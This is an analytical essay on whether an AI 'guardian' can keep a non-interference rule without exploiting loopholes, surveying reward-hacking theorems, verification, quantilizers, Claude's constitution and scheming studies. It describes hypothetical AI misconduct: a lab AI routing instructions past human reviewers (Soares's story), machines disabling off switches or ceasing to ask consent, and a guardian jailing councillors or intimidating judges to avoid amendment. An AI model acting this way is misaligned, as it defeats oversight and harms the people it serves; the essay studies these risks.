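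*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives a general reason to expect gaps in any rule. It compares an AI's reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists have recognized for decades that such contracts are usually impossible, because people can't imagine every situation, courts can't verify every fact, and working out remote cases costs more than it saves. Even a contract to "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect to renegotiate or would prefer a court to decide later with better information.

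Incomplete contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A woman hired to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase that appears in her path, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need similar support from outside the reward function.

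"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that programming a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, people may not care if a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase when the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. The machine would instead need to be able to find out what the surrounding institutions would say about a new case, as a human worker does.

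Such implied terms would close the loopholes most people would recognize as cheating. They would give less guidance on uploads, or on a factory design chosen for its effect on the residents' opinions, because no community has had to settle those questions.

Courts and custom also seem unlikely to bind a far more capable party. The woman avoids the vase partly because others can punish her. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States rejected the judgment, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and paid no compensation. A court wouldn't need to threaten punishment if the guardian were built to obey its rulings, but it would still have to understand what the guardian was doing.

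Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A court might have formal authority over the guardian while the guardian had real authority, because only it understood its plans. They also consider treating a machine's willingness to seek human input as a sign of alignment, since a misaligned machine loses more when it is overruled. But they point out that such a machine could ask only about matters where it expects people to agree. The guardian could submit a thousand flood defences for approval and never mention the heart medicine. Courts also usually wait for a complaint, and a patient whose prescription has become expensive has no reason to suspect the guardian.

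### A machine that is unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would change the guardian's aim instead of its rule. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting, because a refusal is evidence that the action would be bad.

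Suppose the guardian thinks there is an 80% chance that treating a resident is worth 10 to her, all things considered. There is a 20% chance that it is worth −20, because her say over her own body matters more to her than the extra years. Treating her without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If she knows her own interests, asking her and accepting the answer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, analyses the same choice for a robot that could disable its own off switch. As Nayebi summarises in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), to leave the switch alone, the robot has to be uncertain how good disabling it would be and treat the human's actions as important evidence about this.

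Yudkowsky objects that the uncertainty will not last. Suppose that, after years of observing the resident, the guardian is 99% sure that the treatment would be good for her. Treating her without asking is now worth 9.7. If residents mistakenly refuse 5% of the time when the treatment would be good for them, asking is worth only 9.4, so the guardian stops asking. At the original 80%, with the same rate of mistakes, asking would be worth 7.6 and treating without asking only 4. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that has learned what it can from people has no further reason to ask their permission.

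A guardian can learn a resident's preference only if that preference is among the possibilities it started with. This limits the reply that a machine doesn't need to ask once it has learned people's preferences correctly. If a resident cares more about having her refusal respected than about living ten more years, a guardian that knew this would leave her alone. But a guardian that began by considering only whether people prefer long lives or comfortable ones could not find this out. Further evidence would make it more confident of a wrong answer, and it would stop asking when the residents most needed it to listen.

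The guardian could instead be uncertain about the rule. It would treat the wording as evidence about M, the measure the authors had in mind, and carry out a plan p only if it thought the chance that M(p) > 0 was below one in a million. The airborne release would fail this test by a wide margin, since hardly anyone who bans forced injections means to allow forced inhalation. This approach would close the loopholes that the guardian recognizes as loopholes. But it would also block most new kinds of help until someone approved them, and it would give no protection if the guardian became confident in a wrong interpretation of what the authors meant.

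### Proving that a plan complies

Guaranteed safe AI would replace such judgements with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, defines it as a system with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier provides assurance, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The model can leave things out, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

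Dalrymple hoped that the specification could be short. He conjectured that keeping a few features near zero would be enough. This conjecture is called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means "concerning duties"). But even if the hypothesis is true, it covers only people's survival. A non-interference rule also has to stop a superintelligence from giving a million residents a treatment they refused, even if they all survive it.

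A proof would stop a guardian from breaking the rule by mistake or hiding a forbidden step in millions of lines of code. It wouldn't close a loophole, because a plan that uses one satisfies W(p) = 0, and the verifier would correctly certify it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme in this field, accepts that as AI takes over the work of proof, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. One of her examples of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This limit can have the same gap as the stepwise inaction baseline, since a guardian that runs the waterworks could prove that turning off the pumps meets the specification.

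The programme has also changed direction. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper" (unrelated to the machine of that name in Tegmark's book). Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says that AI has progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has therefore moved £18 million from training specialized models to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, which lists Dalrymple as a technical adviser, the £59 million programme is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

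Formal verification has a good record in that field. Ammann cites seL4, a verified microkernel (the core of an operating system), which held up when testers attacked it on real systems, including a helicopter. But engineers can state exactly what a microkernel should do, and nobody has stated exactly what leaving a million people alone requires.

### Whether harm is undecidable

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Suppose there were such a procedure. Given any program T, someone could write a second program that runs T in isolation and, if T finishes, harms a person. The second program is harmful exactly when T halts, so the procedure could tell whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The theorem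 does not necessarily rule out all verification.

This rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects everything else. Such a verifier would reject some harmless programs, but it would never have to approve a harmful one, and engineers could choose to build only the programs it approved. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They consider it unusable for a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input, but this is a practical judgement, not part of the theorem.

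The paper illustrates the difficulty using busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When it was written, nobody had settled the behaviour of about 40 programs with only five internal states. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem remains undecidable.

In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi also reports a proof that nobody can verify the safety of an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent over unlimited time, but that a randomized method can efficiently check safety over any fixed, finite period. He recommends repeated short checks. These would work better on a guardian that might release a drug tomorrow than on one that spends twenty years making the residents dependent on its food.

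### When the world model is wrong

A proof about a model may not hold in the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines agents that plan with an inaccurate model. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the agent uses the model to rank policies by predicted reward. If the agent may use any policy, and the model does not predict the same reward for all of them, then unless this ranking exactly matches the ranking by actual reward, some policy has a higher predicted reward than another but a lower actual reward. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

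Small errors of this kind may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a large one. Let δ be the greatest error in the model's probabilities for the next step (the total variation distance), and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as the effective planning horizon is no longer than

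H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With an error of 1% and ε equal to one step's full reward, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends H to only 101 steps. A guardian that planned decades ahead would need an extremely accurate model of the residents.

The theorem is about how policies are ranked, so it doesn't show that every proof of compliance fails. If the model overestimates interference wherever its predictions are uncertain, a plan that is proven compliant may still be safe in reality. But the guardian then has to give up every plan whose safety depends on details the model leaves out.

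### Unhackable proxies

The world-model theorem follows an earlier one about rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy in place of the true reward. They call the pair hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, they prove that over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), the pair is unhackable only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

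But if the set of policies is finite, as it is when the agent never acts at random, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof needed, that the policies' expected visits to each state and action must not all lie on a single line.) For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

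*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Guarantees that useful proxies are unhackable tend to cover few policies. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies: the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy.

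The theorem applies to a non-interference rule that takes the form of a penalty. If the guardian maximizes V − βW and the authors would have wanted it to maximize V − βM, the first is a proxy for the second, and over all stochastic policies it is hackable unless it is trivial or ranks them identically. The theorem doesn't apply to an absolute ban, which only has to satisfy

if W(p) = 0, then M(p) = 0.

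W can meet this condition without matching M, by forbidding more than M does. For example, a whitelist containing only one harmless plan meets it. Skalse and colleagues mention constrained learning, in which an agent maximizes its reward within limits, as a possible alternative to relying on a reward alone. So their result doesn't rule out a rule without loopholes, but it doesn't show how to write one that still permits useful help.

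### Whether a short rule is easier to convey

Nayebi approaches the problem from the cost of communication. He considers N parties, human or machine, that have to agree on M objectives, which might be values or tasks (this M is a number, unrelated to the measure M(p)). For each objective, their estimates have to end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure. He proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

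M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. (The proof adds up the cost for each pair of parties. A coordinator who collected and announced everyone's estimates might manage with less, but this makes no difference when there are only two parties.)

In his construction, each party has a private number and all must agree on the sum. With ε at 1% and a failure rate of 5%, two parties need at least 5.6 bits per objective. A thousand objectives would need 5,600 bits, about 700 typed characters, which is hardly an obstacle. The bound becomes a serious barrier only if human values involve an astronomical number of separate objectives. The bound does favour a short rule over a full account of human values, but the advantage may be small.

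The number of situations an objective has to distinguish may matter more. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* explains that, under natural assumptions about how the parties communicate, the amount of communication needed also grows with this number. If whether a plan interferes depends on 300 independent yes-or-no facts about the residents, there are 2^300 situations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A rule can be short and still depend on all of them. Conveying it would take little communication only if "interference" followed a simple pattern, as Dalrymple hoped boundaries would. These are also worst-case results, and they don't show that interference is a worst case.

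Nayebi concludes that people should aim for a few well-structured safety goals instead of all human values. He proposes five, in strict order of priority, with the machine's task last, so no gain in the task can justify a loss in safety. A non-interference rule that always outranks the guardian's aim has the same structure. A commenter objects that an agent that maximizes expected value under such a ranking will in practice attend only to its first priority, unless it is certain about everything relevant to that priority. A guardian that could always make interference slightly less likely would spend all its effort doing so and never help anyone.

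Nayebi replies that his safety goals apply to one step at a time and don't depend on long-term predictions. The low-impact goal, which extends Turner's penalty, checks whether a step is reversible compared with doing nothing. That avoids the paralysis, but a guardian bound by such a test could still make the residents dependent on it through a long series of steps, each reversible when it was taken.

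## Whether a guardian can want to keep the rule

The guardian looks for loopholes because it values treating the residents at 10 million life-years and places no value on leaving them alone. A guardian that cared about leaving people alone might not look. Similarly, a guest who respects her host's privacy doesn't usually consider whether his request not to read his letters covers postcards.

### Caring about a thing or about its score

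Alex Turner, who helped devise the attainable utility penalty, argues that loophole search comes from one way of designing agents. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner (2022) imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A child who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling her, but the other child gains from any plan that does, so she would have to judge correctly every plan that child could think of.

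According to Turner, the second child doesn't need a perfect definition of hard work. He defines a value as an influence on decisions that operates in certain situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy on seeing it, and would still value candy without a few of them. These dispositions steer the person's search for plans, but no part of the person looks for the plan that would trigger them most strongly.

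Turner's last step concerns agents that can reflect on their own thinking. Suppose an AI that values diamonds could spend the next hour improving its manufacturing methods or simulating a malign superintelligence that might trick it into a worthless plan. It predicts that the simulation would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on manufacturing. It may still misjudge a plan, but it doesn't search for plans that it would misjudge. Turner considers the nearest unblocked strategy an unsurprising result of building the first kind of child.

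A guardian that tests its plans against a written measure W is like that first child. To be like the second, it would have to value leaving people alone and treat W as a description of what that involves.

However, the guardian also wants the residents to live long. Turner's diamond-maker has only one value, so it has no other value that a mistaken idea of a diamond would serve. A mistaken idea of interference could help the guardian lengthen lives. If it considers buying up the ingredient in the residents' heart medicine and isn't sure whether this counts as interference, millions of life-years depend on its deciding that it doesn't. People in this position often convince themselves that what they want to do is allowed.

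One of Turner's examples suggests a defence. A man is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. Elsewhere he knows this, so he avoids the house and tries to change. A guardian might notice that it reasons badly about refused treatments and leave those decisions to someone else. But its concern for leaving people alone would have to be active before the bad reasoning began.

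### How accurate the value has to be

Training could also give the guardian a slightly different value from the one its designers intended, just as patches could teach it to avoid only what people notice.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that small errors matter less in a constraint than in a goal. He compares honesty with "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI that rejected "schmishonest" options could still behave well in most new situations, just as an image classifier can recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs even though its concept of a cat differs from ours. Producing the most catlike image possible would require a more accurate concept, because the search would push the concept to its extremes. Carlsmith thinks constraints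 work more like the classifier, because an honest person rejects dishonest options and then chooses on other grounds, without looking for the most honest thing to say.

If the guardian that learned a ban from 10,000 examples proposes plans like those in the examples and uses the ban only to reject some of them, at most 0.74% of its proposals will be interference that it fails to recognize. This limit would no longer hold if it searched for the plan with the most life-years. Even 0.74% would be too high if a single plan could affect a million people.

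Carlsmith doesn't think this removes the problem. An AI that tenaciously pursues long-term results pushes against its restrictions. He points out that the argument about unblocked strategies, if it works at all, applies even to an AI that perfectly meets human ideals of duty and virtue, since it could look for an honest and virtuous way to take over. The danger depends on how many routes are open and how much the AI wants what they lead to.

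Carlsmith would limit the AI's opportunities and ambition as well as strengthen its inhibitions. One way to limit ambition is to build an AI that pursues long-term results only because its instructions require it. Such a guardian would extend lives as part of its job and would have no interest in doing so by means outside the job. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability than about superintelligences. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the motives of smarter-than-human AIs if those motives turn out to be strange and poorly understood.

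### A plan that the aversion does not recognize

*Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), by the AI researcher Nate Soares, describes how an AI could have a genuine aversion and still get what the aversion was supposed to rule out. In the story, an AI sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by humans. Its training has taught it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving them. It notices that long sets of instructions cause delays, which happen because the operators stop to review them. The aversion stops it from considering how to avoid the review.

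A general routine for getting unstuck then restates the problem as an abstract network of points and weighted links. The aversion has never applied to such networks, and extending it to them might impair the AI's ability to play strategy games. The AI's solution to the network problem is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The long instructions now get past the reviewers, although the AI never recognized any of its thoughts as deceptive.

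Soares admits that the story is fanciful, but he claims that deceiving the operators really would serve the AI's objectives, and that a more intelligent system has more ways to discover and use such facts. Developers can train away obvious thoughts of deception without much loss of ability, but training away the habit of looking at a problem from another angle would cripple the AI. Another researcher, Mark Xu, asked why the AI would need such an exotic route when a more mundane one might work. Soares thought this was a fair question, though a simpler route would make the aversion easier to get around.

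The argument seems to apply even more strongly to interference. Deceiving people usually involves thinking about what they believe, and that thought can trigger an aversion to deception. The guardian could interfere without thinking about anyone. Suppose it plans its purchases with a program that adjusts 10,000 prices and quantities to maximize a forecast of total life-years. The program recommends buying 40 tonnes of item 612. This raises the forecast because some patients can then no longer afford their heart medicine and switch to the treatment, but the program has no entry for patients.

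What the guardian does next depends on its motive. If it is only averse to certain thoughts, it has no reason to work out what buying item 612 would do to people. In Soares's story, the AI eventually notices that some of its thoughts keep stalling and treats this as a fault to fix. A guardian that valued leaving people alone would want to know how a purchase would affect residents before it bought anything. Soares's argument therefore counts most against training that only punishes recognizable interference. But a guardian with the right value would still have to apply it to every new way of representing a problem and to any machine it builds. Soares notes that an AI could write a second AI without its own aversion, and that doing so isn't itself deceptive.

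He sees two solutions. Developers could ensure that the AI never combines its ways of thinking into a deception, which would require a deep understanding of its mind. Or they could arrange things so that deception doesn't help the AI. For the guardian, this would mean changing its aim to count only extra years that residents had chosen. The forced injection would then gain no life-years instead of 10 million, and the airborne release would also gain none. But the broadcast campaign would still gain 7 million, and the guardian would have a new reason to interpret "chosen" loosely.

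### Side constraints and a utilitarianism of rights

A guardian that cares about non-interference might care about it in the wrong way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick contrasts two ways of taking rights seriously. A side constraint forbids you to violate anyone's rights, whatever else you do. A "utilitarianism of rights" tells you to minimize the total number of violations, whoever commits them. If punishing an innocent man would calm a mob that is killing people in revenge for a crime, the utilitarianism of rights favours punishing him, while the side constraint forbids it.

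Let I_a(p) be the amount that agent a interferes with the residents if the guardian carries out plan p. A guardian of the second kind chooses the plan with the smallest

Σ I_a(p), added up over all agents a.

A guardian under a side constraint only has to satisfy

I_g(p) = 0,

where g is the guardian itself.

Suppose the domain has 20,000 assaults a year, and the guardian could prevent 15,000 of them by locking up the 2,000 residents most likely to attack someone. If each assault and each imprisonment counts as one act of interference, the minimizing guardian locks them up. It also has a reason to prevent births, because people who never exist can't interfere with anyone. The constrained guardian does neither, but it also stands by during a massacre unless the rule has an exception. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror".

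### The night-watchman's objective

Dalrymple's objective for his night-watchman describes an outcome, even though the idea comes from Nozick. It scores the world by its worst-off citizen, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall from a baseline of natural resources. Leaving resources aside and writing v_i for the severity of the violations that citizen i suffers, the watchman maximizes

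U = min over i of (−v_i).

The formula doesn't distinguish between violations by the watchman and violations by anyone else. Suppose a murder has a severity of 100 and confinement at home has a severity of 5. If the watchman could prevent one murder only by confining all one million residents, confining them would raise U from −100 to −5. A guardian that minimized total severity would refuse, because the confinements would total 5 million. So looking only at the worst-off citizen makes the watchman more willing to impose small violations on everyone.

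Scoring outcomes by the worst-off citizen can also make the watchman indifferent to serious violations. Once a murder has happened that the watchman can't undo, U stays at −100, and preventing a second murder doesn't improve the score. Breaking ties by comparing the second-worst-off citizens, then the third, would correct this, but it wouldn't stop the watchman from confining everyone to prevent the first murder.

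Dalrymple published the formula in a short social media post, so it may be unfair to treat it as a finished design. In February 2023 he suggested that the watchman should perhaps only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. By August he hoped to keep superintelligent systems in a box and extract only plans for limited tasks, and only if the plans provably don't violate people's boundaries. That requirement is closer to a side constraint, because it applies to what the plan itself does.

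### Violations the guardian expects to commit later

A rule that covers only the guardian's own conduct still leaves open whether the guardian should break it now to avoid breaking it more often later. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) considers AIs that follow deontological ethics, which judges acts mainly by whether they respect duties rather than by how much good they do. Several philosophers hold that someone should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating more later. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that believes creating new people is wrong and expects humans to use it to create vast numbers of them. If the AI tries to minimize its own future wrongs, its best plan may be to exterminate humanity first.

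The guardian could reason in the same way about amendments. Suppose it expects the residents to change the rule in ten years and order it to treat the 450,000 who still refuse. It could prevent the amendment by locking up 20 councillors today, which would reduce the number of people it ever interferes with from 450,000 to 20.

To avoid this, the constraint has to apply to the act the guardian is now considering. Carlsmith describes an honest agent that won't lie now even if its refusal will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. Such an agent can look inconsistent because its goal changes over time, from not lying today to not lying tomorrow. Some theorists expect advanced AIs to outgrow this, since agents without one stable goal can end up paying for a series of choices that leaves them where they started. Carlsmith doubts that these arguments rule out changing goals, and he thinks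 such inconsistency may do the agent little harm.

### When every act carries some risk

A strict side constraint requires the guardian to know that a plan won't interfere with anyone, which the guardian can never know. D'Alessandro points out that if a rule forbids every act with some chance of serious harm, it forbids almost everything. A rule that permits acts below some level of risk has to set that level arbitrarily, and it gives an agent that must choose between two forbidden acts no way to tell which is worse. He finds no solution that philosophers widely accept.

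What a threshold permits also depends on how the guardian groups its acts. Suppose the guardian may do anything with less than a 0.1% chance of interfering with a resident, and it carries out 5,000 acts a day that each fall just under the limit. It will interfere with almost five residents a day on average while following the rule. If it instead counts the day's acts as one plan, the risk is far above the threshold and it may do none of them. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this kind in 2006.

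D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, which suggests that an agent with strong duties against causing harm should do as little as possible. Many everyday acts slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Whoever acts then partly causes everything those children suffer, whereas someone who does nothing merely allows other children to suffer. A guardian that sold food to the residents would, within a year, change who was born in the domain. D'Alessandro favours Charlotte Unruh's reply that causing harm is especially bad only if the act raises somebody's risk of suffering it. The guardian could then sell food, as long as the sale didn't make any particular resident more likely to be harmed.

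Like Nayebi's critic, Carlsmith worries that an absolute prohibition would crowd out everything else, so he would give each constraint a large but finite weight. Let k be the number of life-years the guardian would give up to avoid interfering with one resident. Suppose a flood warning would save 8,000 life-years but has a 1% chance of causing a panic that injures 50 people. If those injuries count as interference by the guardian, the expected number of people interfered with is 0.5, so it sends the warning only if k is below 16,000. But if intimidating five judges would let it treat everyone and gain 2 million life-years per judge, k has to exceed 2 million to stop it. No single weight would both allow the warning and prevent the intimidation. The drafters would have to count intimidating a judge as more than 125 times as serious as an injury in a panic, and make similar comparisons for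 cases they hadn't foreseen.

### Searching less hard

If designers can't give the guardian the right motive, they could weaken its search by making it a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If the threshold is 5 million life-years, the guardian may accept the airborne release, which gains 9.6 million, as readily as a harmless plan that gains 6 million. It might also build a second machine that looks for the best plan, since doing so would meet the threshold too.

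The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful version, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts with a base distribution γ, such as the plans that a human public-health team might propose, with their probabilities. It ranks these plans by V, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So for any cost c(p) that is never negative,

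expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the team's proposals contains a loophole that would get everyone treated against their will. A maximizer that found such a proposal would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q set to 1% would choose one with probability at most 1 in 1,000. Unlike a written rule, the quantilizer provides this kind of bound for any measure of harm, including interference as the people who wrote the rule would have judged it, even though nobody has written that measure down.

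The protection weakens with repetition. After about 700 independent decisions, the chance of at least one such loophole could reach 50%. The protection also depends on the base distribution. If 3% of the team's proposals involved compulsory treatment and these scored highest, a 1% quantilizer would always choose one of them. A guardian limited to plans that a human team might propose would also give up much of the benefit of superintelligence, and might never have developed the treatment.

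### Refusal in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is a practical attempt to write side constraints for an AI. It lists a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic explains that these limit Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, but the constraint doesn't require it to prevent such attacks by any available means. Claude should also keep to a constraint even if it will predictably be retrained to break one later as a result, so it shouldn't try to minimize its own future violations.

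Anthropic's constraints on Claude can't conflict, because Claude can satisfy all of them by refusing. Anthropic also reserves them for flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing something forbidden or thinks that quite likely, and leaves less certain cases to Claude's judgement. This avoids paralysis, but a guardian that wanted a loophole would look for one among the uncertain cases.

Refusing is a safe default for an assistant, but not for a guardian that runs the waterworks. The guardian's designers would have to keep it out of such roles or specify another default, such as running the pumps as before until human engineers take over.

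### Training on reasons

Most of the constitution explains Anthropic's reasons, in the hope that Claude will agree with them. Anthropic worries that narrow rules teach unintended lessons. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this didn't help, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A guardian that learned only "do not inject residents" might similarly conclude that everything else is allowed.

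Some experiments suggest that what a model learns from an example depends on the apparent reason for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't tell them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code produced almost no such answers. This doesn't show that explaining a rule would make a model follow its spirit.

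OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, came closer to testing that in 2025. They trained two models to reason about written principles against covert action before answering. Across a range of tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The study mainly compared the models before and after training, so it doesn't separate the effect of understanding the principles from the effect of practising good behaviour. The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions.

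That makes the result hard to apply to a guardian. As Carlsmith explains, developers have to train and test an AI where it can't do serious harm, then rely on it to behave the same way where it can. A guardian that valued leaving people alone and one that was waiting for an opportunity to interfere could behave identically in every safe test. To compare training methods, researchers could teach one copy of a model the rule alone and another the rule with its reasons, then give both copies new loopholes. Even then, they would have to keep the models from realizing they were being tested.
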